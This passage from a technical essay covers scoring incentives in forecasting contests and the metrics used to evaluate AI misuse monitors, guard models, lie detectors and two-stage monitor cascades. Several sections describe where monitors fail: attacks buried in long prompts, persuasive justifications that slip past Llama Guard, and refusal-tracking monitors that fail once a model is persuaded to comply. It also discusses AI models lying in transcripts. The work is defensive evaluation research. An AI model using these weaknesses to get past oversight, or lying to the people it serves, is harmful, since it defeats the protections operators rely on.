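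Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed a game of this kind with two forecasters and one event. Each forecaster wanted both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. It gives the example of two forecasters who believe the event's probability is 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first instead reports anything above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

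A different scoring rule can't fully solve this. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. In a contest over one event, once the rivals have reported, any forecast has one of four results: it wins either way, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. There are infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so some different forecasts must have the same result, and a forecaster who believes one of them does no better by reporting it than by reporting another. The proof rules out a guarantee that honesty is strictly best, but it doesn't show that everyone gains by lying.

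### Drawing the winner by lot

With randomness, the guarantee is possible. Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which forecaster i, one of n, wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others),

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls according to how they did compared with the rest. The chances always add up to 1. Only Rᵢ depends on the forecaster's own report, so the way to maximise the chance of winning is to maximise the expected score. Among the ten forecasters who believe 0.6, the one who reports 1.0 would now cut their chance from 10% to 8.4%.

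The drawback is that the lottery barely favours the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. If one of ten forecasters has a Brier score of 0.10 and the other nine have 0.20, the best one wins 11% of the time and each of the others wins 9.9%. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can do better for a single event and two forecasters. Adding events doesn't help this version, because it averages each forecaster's chances over the events.

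A second version does improve with more events. It runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It is truthful as long as forecasters believe the events are independent. With enough events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But in the example with scores of 0.10 and 0.20, the best forecaster would need about 6,500 events to have a 97.5% chance of finishing ahead of one particular rival. An ordinary contest between honest forecasters would need about 35, if the difference between their scores on an event had a standard deviation of 0.3.

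Other researchers have proposed a compromise that adds random noise to the choice of winner. It keeps forecasters approximately honest and needs far fewer events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either mechanism. They attribute this partly to the randomness. The best team can lose by chance, which organisers would understandably want to avoid.

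### When the favourite plays safe

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that gambling can still help an entrant win when there are many events, and that the best forecaster may be the one who is dishonest. Organisers therefore can't always rely on having many events to make a lottery unnecessary, though they often assume they can.

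In one example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and always answer 50%. The informed forecaster is far ahead on average and can lose only through a run of surprises. Moving every forecast towards 50% worsens the forecaster's expected score but reduces the damage from such a run. The proof shows that with enough events, moving halfway to 50% gives a better chance of winning than any nearly honest strategy, as long as the rivals are nearly honest too. If every event has a 90% probability and there are at least 32 events, always reporting 70% gives a better chance of winning than staying within about four percentage points of 90%.

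This refutes the common belief about what forecasters will report, but it doesn't show that they have much to gain. If the rivals answer exactly 50%, the informed forecaster wins if the share of surprises is below the midpoint between 50% and the probability they gave to a surprise. Someone who reports 90% wins if fewer than 30% of events are surprises, and someone who reports 70% wins if fewer than 40% are. The table gives the resulting chances of an outright win.

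| Events | True probability | Honest forecast | Halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 60% | 82% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 99.93% | over 99.99% |

Hedging matters a lot in the middle row, where the favourite's advantage is small enough for luck to overturn it. In the other two rows, the favourite would win anyway. An organiser who only wants to find the best forecaster therefore loses little, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins. But one who wants to use the forecasts gets 70% when the true probability is 90%, however many events there are.

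The same paper also finds that two forecasters competing against each other will both be nearly honest if their scores are uncertain enough and each thinks the contest is close, which roughly means a chance of winning between 20% and 80%. The chance of winning rises with the score along an S-shaped curve whose middle is almost straight. Where the curve is straight, the report that maximises the expected score also maximises the chance of winning.

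Making a contest longer helps meet one of the two conditions but works against the other. More events straighten the middle of the curve, but they also widen the gap between the forecasters, until the weaker one has no realistic chance of winning and might as well gamble. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, who will probably have been lucky. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect even skilled forecasters in a large field to exaggerate, though they haven't proved it.

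### Luck, and scoring against the crowd

Even if everyone is honest, chance can put a weaker entrant first. Suppose an event has a 5% probability, a strong forecaster says 6%, and a weak one says 30%. The event happens one time in 20, and then the weak forecaster gets the better score. A large field contains many weak forecasters, and some of them will have made errors that happened to improve their scores.

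Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated forecasting tournaments to test how much this matters. In one tournament with 100 participants and 30 questions about quantities, a perfect forecaster who knew the true distributions had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five. Forecasters who were somewhat wrong about where the distributions were centred each had about a 15% chance, including a group modelled as unskilled. In another tournament, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters did best if they took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Lucky unskilled forecasters came next, and honest skilled ones came last.

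The gains from cheating were smaller in a tournament of five questions with 30 ordinary rivals. A perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% when distorting two answers. With about ten or more questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. These figures depend on invented populations of forecasters, so they show that the effect can be large, but not how large it usually is.

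Srinivasan and colleagues try to remove the luck without adding a lottery. Their mechanism is called WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". To score a forecaster on a question, it uses the other questions to find the most accurate of the other forecasters, then averages their forecasts on the question being scored. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecaster's own forecast and that average. In the example above, the average might be 4%, so the strong forecaster who said 6% would get a good score even though the event happened.

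WOMAC was tested on two past tournaments (1,683 forecasters on 50 questions, and 304 forecasters on 58). Forecasters were repeatedly scored on 5 to 40 questions to see how well those scores predicted their Brier scores on ten others. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of forecasters came closest to the real outcomes, but the exact share made little difference.

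That is decent evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently. It doesn't show whether WOMAC encourages honesty, because the people in those tournaments were trying to do well on a different score. The theoretical case for honesty is also indirect. The paper proves that forecasters have no reason to lie if the organiser scores them against the true probabilities, given certain assumptions about their errors, but WOMAC's average only approximates those probabilities. Forecasters might instead try to guess what the top group will say. The paper argues that this is unlikely to be a problem because real outcomes decide who is in the group, but someone with good information that the group lacks would still lose points for using it.

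### A rule that rewarded 74% for a belief of 10%

A winner-take-all prize distorts forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen found that some forecasting platforms also had an improper rule, including Good Judgment Open (from which the company Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters"), CSET-Foretell (run by a Georgetown University research centre) and others built by the company Cultivate Labs.

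The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days that a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days up to then. Take a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after 52. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. In the first case those two weeks make up the whole score, and in the second they make up 2/52 of it, so the expected penalty is

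0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.74, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest report of 10%. In the paper's most extreme case, someone who believes 1% should report 99.86%. That figure contains an arithmetic slip, but the correct answer is still about 88%. The organiser can fix the problem by dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length. Both terms then get the factor 2/52, and the best report is 10% again.

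It is less certain whether the rule changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's forecast was suspiciously high at first. They don't think forecasters did this on purpose, and one question is very little evidence. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with IARPA during an earlier tournament, where the other participants voted against a correction. It also said its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

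CSET-Foretell no longer takes forecasts. It became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which RAND has closed. The remaining archive ranks people by relative Brier score, which compares their score with the crowd's. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) named the same measure and didn't mention any change to the treatment of questions that closed early. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule.

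Under the usual Brier score in tournament research, forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting until the answer is more obvious. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that this happens because the score averages over the days since a forecaster's first forecast. Of the 22 studies they list, 19 used this score. They propose strictly proper alternatives that take timing into account, and recommend one that gives later errors steadily more weight.

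When a question resolves early, the forecasting platform Metaculus counts the score as zero for the rest of the question's planned life. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasters could otherwise gain by predicting close to 100% at the start and lowering the figure later.

Metaculus has also moved away from prizes for a few top places. Since March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total peer score, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. A peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Metaculus describes this prize rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

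Squaring still leaves some reward for gambling, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, and gambling raises the variance. If everyone believes an event is 60% likely, and one forecaster reports 80% while the rest are honest, the gambler's peer score is +29 if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't, an average loss of about 10 points. The gamble nevertheless raises the expected square for anyone who expects fewer than about 115 points from the other questions. The median peer score on yes-or-no questions is about 2, so a typical forecaster would need almost 60 other questions to expect that many points. The description therefore seems right for strong forecasters in a long tournament, but too generous for average ones in a short tournament.

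### What entrants have admitted to

The clearest documented case of strategic entry comes from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entrants in its annual basketball contest forecast the probability that each team would beat each other team in a US college tournament, and may submit two sets of forecasts. In 2017 the top five won prizes. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues quote the interview as evidence that misreporting is a real problem, and they note that modelling rivals takes time away from modelling the games.

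The interview shows that Landgraf tried to optimise his chance of a prize, but not that this is why he won. Interviewers talk to winners, so readers don't hear from the entrants who gambled and finished near the bottom. Still, the contestants submitted the output of statistical models, which makes their contest closer to a classifier contest than a geopolitical tournament is.

Sempere and Lawsen give an example that doesn't involve a prize for first place. CSET-Foretell asked whether the US government would sue a large technology company within four years. A forecaster in the platform's top 1% wrote that a "yes" would bring in many points, while a "no" could only come years later, when they probably wouldn't care about their score. Even a proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts if entrants value early points more than late ones.

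Competition also affects what entrants tell each other. A top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started writing fewer comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing what they knew wasn't to their advantage. Seven of the top ten at the time commented on 15% or fewer of the questions they forecast.

### From forecasts to classifiers

None of this evidence comes from a contest between classifiers, and the accounts of the four detection contests don't describe anyone gambling on purpose. What follows is inferred from how such contests work.

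The most obvious difference is the number of cases. Suppose a detector gives each test case a probability of 0.6, and that probability is correct. Changing it to 1.0 on a single case would improve the Brier score 60% of the time. If the detector's builders make the same change on 10,000 independent cases, the average score is almost certain to get worse, by 0.16, give or take 0.004.

Gambling on only a few cases doesn't work either, even when the top entries are very close. To win, the runner-up in the Deepfake Detection Challenge needed to reduce its total log loss by 4.4 over 10,000 videos. Changing a 60% forecast to nearly 100% saves at most 0.51. The team would have needed nine such gambles to all succeed, which has a probability of about 1%.

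But test cases often aren't independent. If 1,000 of the videos come from a new method of forgery, a detector that relies on some visual flaw may work on nearly all of them or almost none. The entrant is then in much the same position as someone forecasting a single event, however many videos there are.

Suppose the builders think there is a 60% chance that their detector will classify 95% of these videos correctly, and a 40% chance that it will do no better than a coin flip. The honest level of confidence is then 77%, its overall chance of being right about any one of them. If the builders leave it at 95% instead, their expected log loss on the group rises from 0.54 to 0.73. But there is a 60% chance that the detector works, in which case the higher confidence lowers their log loss over all 10,000 videos by 0.012. That is half the gap between first and tenth place in the Deepfake Detection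 Challenge, so it could easily have decided the contest.

Bets like this could have contributed to the difference between the public and final rankings there, but so could failed attempts at calibration. Nobody can tell a deliberate bet from ordinary overconfidence from the scores alone.

Hedging is just as hard to identify, since the TrojAI teams that clipped their forecasts may have had honest reasons to. Monroe and colleagues' result suggests checking which teams clip most. Teams that know they are well ahead have a reason to hedge more than the evidence supports, while teams that know they are behind have a reason to stop clipping.

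Exaggerating scores doesn't change AUC, so an entrant can gamble only by changing how it ranks cases. Suppose a test set contains two equally large groups, one with 80% harmful cases and the other with 20%, and the entrant has no idea which is which. The detector can't separate harmful from harmless cases within either group. If it mixes the two groups evenly in its ranking, its AUC is 0.5. If it ranks one whole group above the other, its AUC is 0.8 if the guess is right and 0.2 if it is wrong.

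The average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, so this bet does not lower expected AUC. Under the Brier score or log loss, treating a 50% chance as a certainty always worsens the expected score. AUC therefore removes one way to gamble but does not penalize another. Averaging the AUC of each dataset, as Aletheia's Quest did, makes bets about the order of whole datasets pointless, but entrants can still bet on the order of groups within a dataset.

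The flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found could also appear in tests of AI agent monitors. Suppose that a monitor estimates at every step the probability that a run will end in harm, and that a run stops when harm occurs. If the evaluator averages the monitor's Brier score within each run and then across runs, the first steps of short, harmful runs count for more than the first steps of long, harmless ones. With the same numbers as before (10% of runs end in harm after two steps and the rest continue harmlessly for 52), a monitor gets the best score by starting every run with an estimate of 74%. Weighting every step equally across all runs removes the incentive to overstate the risk at the start.

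Neither of the proposed remedies fits classifier contests well. The lottery that improves with more events needs a bounded score for each case, so it can't use log loss or AUC, and it assumes that cases are independent. It also needs more cases as the number of entrants grows. The Deepfake Detection Challenge had 2,114 participants. If the best of ten entrants needs about 6,500 cases to be fairly sure of beating a given rival, the best of 2,114 would need about 1.7 million.

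WOMAC is meant for contests with very noisy outcomes. In a deepfake or backdoor contest, the organisers usually know the right answer because they made the fake or planted the trojan, so there is much less luck to remove. Scoring against the other entrants could also penalise a detector for catching an attack that the others missed. If the leading detectors all give a new kind of attack a probability of 0.1 and one detector gives it 0.9, that detector's Brier penalty is 0.01 against the true label but 0.64 against the leaders' average.

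## Metrics in internal evaluations of deployed monitors

When a developer compares versions of its own monitor, the metric determines which of the many candidates it keeps, even though there is no prize to gamble for. Engineers usually train all the candidates on log loss and then choose between them using a metric closer to what the monitor has to do.

### How Google chose a probe for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used the weighted error described earlier to choose between their cyberattack probes. It gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to misses and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Their published figures match a formula that averages the error rates within each group before weighting them. The miss rate, for example, is the unweighted average over five kinds of attack, including short requests, attacks spread over several turns and attacks buried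 in long prompts.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. The ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while an attack might take up only a sentence or two. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens dilutes such attacks, and it missed 99% of them. A plain attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. The designs that did better all include a step that takes a maximum. One computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Another came from AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well.

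The team chose the rolling-window probe, which had an error of 2.64%, for further experiments. A variant of the same probe had a lower error, 2.50%, but its results varied much more between training runs. The differences among the top designs were not statistically significant. Training a plain attention probe directly on long prompts gave an error of 2.38%, at 22 times the training cost.

The choice of design mattered far more than the choice among the 100 training runs of each design. The typical run's error fell from 6.4% with the averaging linear probe to 2.7% with the rolling-window probe, while picking the best run by validation error reduced error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The run with the lowest validation error often didn't have the lowest test error. The plain attention probe that the team kept had a test error of 3.5%, but one of the other 99 runs had 1.8%, lower than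 any classifier in the main comparison. Some of that gap is luck, since the best of 100 runs on any test will look better than it is. The validation data may also have contributed. The paper's description of its data lists only short ordinary prompts and short attacks for validation, although an appendix lists other kinds too. If the description is right, selection by validation error couldn't penalise a run for failing on long prompts.

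Plain AUC on familiar data would not have shown the problem either. When the team tested the designs on unrelated classification tasks, where the training and test cases were of the same kind, the plain attention probe had a median AUC of 0.98, level with the AlphaEvolve design.

### What changed when misses counted for less

The team first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the selected thresholds led to very high miss rates. They published both sets of results. The table ranks four of the 15 classifiers that appear in both sets. The probes got new thresholds, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have no threshold to adjust, so their flags are the same in both columns.

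| Classifier | Error and rank, misses weighted 5 | Error and rank, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% (2nd) | 0.94% (4th) |
| Rolling-window probe | 2.64% (5th) | 0.88% (2nd) |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% (8th) | 0.94% (3rd) |

With the lower weight, a probe that missed 92% of long attacks came third. Long attacks are one of five kinds, so missing all of them added only as much to the error as flagging 0.8% of long ordinary prompts, or 4% with a weight of 5. Neither figure is obviously right. An operator who thinks attackers will look for the weakest kind of input might prefer to judge a probe by its worst miss rate instead of its average.

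The rolling-window probe's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last column is also fragile. Pro missed fewer attacks (19% against 29% on average) and raised slightly fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. It did worse only on the harmless security questions, which have a weight of only 2. The published rates for the multi-turn questions are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably 61 of them. Pro flagged eight and the probe flagged one. If Pro had flagged two fewer, the classifiers would have tied in that column.

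Revising a metric after seeing what it selects is reasonable and probably common, but it means the final ranking depends partly on how the team reacted to earlier rankings. According to the paper's text, one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but the main table ranks Flash and Pro above that probe. Publishing the results under both sets of weights lets readers see how much the results depend on the weights.

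### Fixing the false alarms instead of pricing them

Anthropic's engineers compared designs for their misuse filters at low false-positive rates, rather than assigning a penalty to false alarms. They used log-space AUC in 2025 and a fixed refusal rate of 0.1% for the newer version.

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the FPR but dropped them because the discontinuities were confusing. Under a limit of 0.10%, a probe with an FPR of 0.11% fails no matter how many attacks it catches, while one at 0.09% passes. Setting each probe's threshold to meet the limit avoids this, but a yes-or-no classifier such as Gemini 2.5 Flash has no threshold to adjust. A weighted error can rank probes and yes-or-no classifiers together.

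The two approaches can favour different designs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed a probe that keeps a running average of its token scores, giving each new token half the weight, and takes the highest value of that average. Google's version of the probe ranked 14th of 16 on the weighted error. It flagged 14% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn security questions, but it missed only 7% of attacks on average, against 12% for the top-ranked classifier. These results don't show that Anthropic chose badly, because the companies' probes run on different models, target different kinds of misuse and use different thresholds.

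### Log loss against a false-alarm budget

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) directly tested what happens when developers select by log loss but then operate within a false-alarm budget. They instructed seven models that read both images and text to answer U for unsafe or S for safe, and used the probability each model gave to U as the first token as its score. They wrote 15 versions of the instruction, which differed only in wording and in what the model could add after its answer.

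For each model, they picked the instruction with the lowest log loss on 8,109 labelled training images from the UnsafeBench dataset. They also picked the instruction that caught the most unsafe images within each false-alarm budget. Judging by their detection rates, the two criteria led to different instructions for every model at all three budgets. The table shows averages over the seven models on 2,037 test images, with thresholds fixed in training.

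| Training budget | Chosen by log loss: TPR (FPR) | Chosen for the budget: TPR (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% (1.0%) | 11.3% (1.3%) |
| 5% | 17.2% (5.4%) | 30.7% (5.9%) |
| 10% | 26.9% (10.4%) | 44.2% (11.3%) |

The instruction chosen for the budget caught more in all 21 cases. It also raised slightly more false alarms on average, but that explains little of the difference. When the team compared the same instructions at exactly equal false positive rates, the one chosen for the budget still caught more in 19 cases.

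Two models account for much of the average difference. At the 5% budget, the TPR rose from 3.5% to 33.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 3.0% to 34.9% for Gemma-3-12B. For the other five models, it rose from about 23% to 29%.

For both of those models, the instruction chosen by log loss ranked images worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.37. With that instruction, Qwen gave the wrong answer for 59% of the training images, against 31% for a typical instruction. But it was more than 90% confident in only 29% of its mistakes, against a typical 71%. The other instructions ranked the images far better, but log loss penalized their confident mistakes very heavily. All 15 were so overconfident that answering 50% every time would have given a better log loss.

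Most of the harm from selecting by log loss came from comparing raw scores. Weng and colleagues also ran a search in which they calibrated each instruction's scores before comparing log losses, usually with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The instructions chosen this way had an average TPR of 28.3% at an FPR of 5.1%, close to the 30.7% at 5.9% for those chosen for the budget. For Qwen3-VL-8B, selecting after calibration gave a TPR of 31.7%, compared with 3.5% when selecting on raw scores.

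Platt scaling normally leaves the order of an instruction's scores unchanged, so it can't improve that instruction's detection at a fixed budget. It helped here by changing which instruction was selected. A developer who selects on log loss should therefore calibrate every candidate first, then check the selected one at the intended budget.

None of these choices kept false alarms within budget on different data. On a second collection, HoliSafe-Bench, thresholds set for a 5% FPR produced average FPRs of 16% to 17% with uncalibrated scores, and 19.5% for the instructions the team calibrated before selection. For individual models with the instruction chosen by log loss, the FPR ranged from 0.4% to 52%. At an equal 5% FPR on the new collection, instructions chosen for the budget still caught more unsafe inputs than those chosen by log loss (20% versus 12%).

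### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

A chatbot that refuses some harmful requests is already a detector with a single operating point, so a monitor that costs money to build and run should add something to it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors with the models' own refusals on 15 open models. They used 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded to look more innocent, and 536 harmless ones, reworded to look more alarming. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

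Some of the monitors read the model's activations at the end of the user's request, and others read them just before the reply begins. One of them, Latent Guard, measures whether the activations are closer to those of typical harmful or harmless prompts. The table also includes classifiers that use only the prompt's text. All figures are medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
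|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | (one operating point) | 32.1% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Small network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier | 0.811 | 39.5% |

AUC alone would have been misleading. The linear probe has a higher AUC than Latent Guard just before the reply but catches 12 percentage points fewer harmful prompts. The probe, the small network and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same AUC but catch between 31.5% and 39.5% of harmful prompts. On test prompts similar to the training ones, nearly every monitor has an AUC above 0.99, so AUC would have given no basis for choosing among them.

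AUC would also have made refusal look much worse than the linear probe, even though the two detect almost the same share of harmful prompts at the same FPR. Refusal has only one operating point, and drawing straight lines from it to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot gives an area of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, or about 0.64. The probe's AUC is 0.809, and the extra area comes from thresholds with more false alarms.

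The monitor that caught the most, at 43.9%, may be less useful than it appears. Mishra and colleagues found that activations just before the reply mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. On prompts where two models behaved differently, each model's score tended to follow its own behaviour. A monitor that tracks refusal is likely to fail when an attacker has persuaded the model to comply, which is when the operator needs it. At the end of the request, scores depended much less on what the particular model would do, but the monitors did not clearly outperform refusal.

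The refusal baseline is also too low. The team counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Part of Latent Guard's apparent gain over the model therefore comes from the phrase list undercounting the model's refusals.

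The result depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to measure the false-alarm rate, so an FPR budget is hard to interpret without a description of them. When the threshold was set only on innocent requests containing violent words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination", the linear probe's catch rate was 47 percentage points higher than refusal's. When the threshold was set on harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style language, the probe's catch rate was 8 points lower than refusal's. At the first threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless requests, while the typical model refused 4% of them.

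Operators would normally run a monitor alongside the model's own refusals. For them, the best measure is the share of harmful requests the monitor catches among those the model would answer, at an acceptable false positive rate on harmless requests the model would also answer. Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, caught 18% of the harmful prompts that the models answered, and Llama Guard 3 caught 19%, a smaller gap than in the table.

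### Guard models ranked by recall

Guard models are classifiers that companies release for filtering chatbot traffic. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranked 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of which were unsafe. They ranked the models by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. That may be true, but recall gives no weight to false alarms, so a program that flagged every text would rank first.

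Alibaba's Qwen Guard came first on the benchmark, with a recall of 84%. It answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the benchmark counted "controversial" as unsafe. The table shows its results with "controversial" counted as unsafe and as safe. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard model | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, controversial counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 0.756 |
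| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 0.761 |
| Qwen Guard, controversial counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 0.586 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7% | 0.380 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.707 |

Nvidia's Nemotron Safety ranks first on both F1 and accuracy, while Qwen Guard ranks only fifth on accuracy. F1 is not a safe alternative, because a model that flags everything would rank seventh on it, ahead of half of the real models.

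Counting "controversial" as safe would have dropped Qwen Guard from first to tenth on recall. Even at that stricter setting, it beats ShieldGemma on both recall and FPR, and its recall is nearly twice that of GPT-OSS Safeguard at about the same FPR. The paper calls models with low recall dangerously conservative, but its results don't show whether such a model is bad at detecting harm or has a strict default threshold.

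The better setting depends on how common unsafe messages are in the traffic. If one message in 1,000 is unsafe and the error rates stay the same, moving from the strict setting to the loose one would produce about 1,050 extra false alarms for every extra unsafe message caught.

Those error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. All the safe texts come from one collection of internet text, and a text counted as safe if its automated toxicity score was at most 0.5. More than half of the safe texts scored between 0.4 and 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.4, Qwen Guard's FPR would have fallen from 46% to about 33%, which is still far too high for refusing requests automatically.

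Mishra and colleagues added a persuasive justification to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged. At its default threshold, the model then flagged only 11% of them, yet its scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count this as a failure to recognise harm, even though a lower threshold could recover many of the detections.

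The guard-model benchmark also reports a ROC-AUC column, but its values equal each model's balanced accuracy at its default threshold, so they appear to come from the yes-or-no verdicts. ShieldGemma's 0.67 in that column therefore shouldn't be compared with an AUC that Mishra and colleagues calculated from continuous scores.

### Two studies of lie detectors

Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have both found that lie detectors generalise poorly, but they report this using different metrics. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied in a transcript. They trained on log loss, decided when to stop using the loss on held-out examples, and reported AUC. They preferred AUC to accuracy because a misplaced threshold alone can give a poorly calibrated detector low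 accuracy.

AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no training.

AUC suits this comparison because some of the detectors choose between two letters and others write a score from 1 to 100. It also supports the conclusion about generalisation, since a threshold that no longer fits can't have caused the drop. But AUC doesn't measure how many lies an operator would catch. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an operator would catch about half of the lies at an FPR of 1% if the AUC were 0.95, and 6% to 9% if it were 0.70 to 0.75.

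Cooney and colleagues at the UK institute reported both AUC and balanced accuracy. Their probe's median AUC of 0.75 does not show that it matches the Gemma detectors on unfamiliar lies, because the models, the kinds of lie and the rules for labelling lies all differ. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, review their first set of labels, about a quarter of them changed. Changing that many labels is enough to move an AUC by more than the differences such a comparison would measure.

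Readers can compare detectors within each study, and both studies support the same broad conclusion about unfamiliar lies. To rank a detector from one study against a detector from the other, an evaluator would have to run both on the same transcripts with the same labels. For the result to be useful to operators, the evaluator would also have to set both thresholds on the same harmless answers.

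### Two-stage monitors

Many developers combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one. In the simplest arrangement, the first stage passes suspicious cases to the second, and only the second can flag them. The system's rates are then products:

system TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

system FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂,

where the second stage's rates cover only the cases that it receives. The second stage can undo the first stage's false alarms but can't recover its misses. The first stage therefore needs a high TPR at a pass-on rate that the operator can afford, and the second needs a low FPR without losing too many of the harmful cases.

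Suppose Monitor B, from the example of a million cases, sends its whole suspicious group of 1,000 harmful cases and 99,900 harmless ones to a second stage. If the second stage catches 90% of the harmful cases and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces 900 correct flags and 999 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, Monitor B alone catches 1% of the harmful cases, and Monitor A alone catches 60%.

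Monitor B is the better first stage only if the operator can handle passing on more than about 6.3% of traffic. At a pass-on rate of 5.5%, the rate in Anthropic's live trial, Monitor B would pass on about 55% of the harmful cases and Monitor A about 62%. To choose between them, the evaluator has to measure each monitor's TPR at the pass-on rate the operator can handle, because neither AUC nor the TPR at the system's final FPR would show which is the better first stage.

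Evaluators need to test the second stage on the cases that the first stage passes on, because those are harder than ordinary traffic. Suppose a second stage flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless cases. If its mistakes are unrelated to Monitor B's, it will raise about 100 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless cases it receives. If all its mistakes involve chemistry conversations that Monitor B also flags, it will raise 999 false alarms, and the first stage will have saved computing time but prevented no false alarms. In Anthropic's trial, the whole system flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on.

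In Google's system, the probe can also flag cases by itself. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The system clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the higher one and sends the rest to a Gemini model. The probe needs to be reliable at both ends of its range because nothing checks its most confident flags.

The procedure for choosing the two thresholds sorts the prompts by the probe's score and starts by sending all of them to the language model. It can then save calls to the model by letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompts or flag the highest-scoring ones. Each step also changes the weighted error, sometimes reducing it, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The procedure repeatedly takes whichever step adds the least error per call saved. The resulting pairs of thresholds give the lowest error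 available at each level of compute, apart from small gaps that an operator can fill by using one pair for some prompts and another for the rest.

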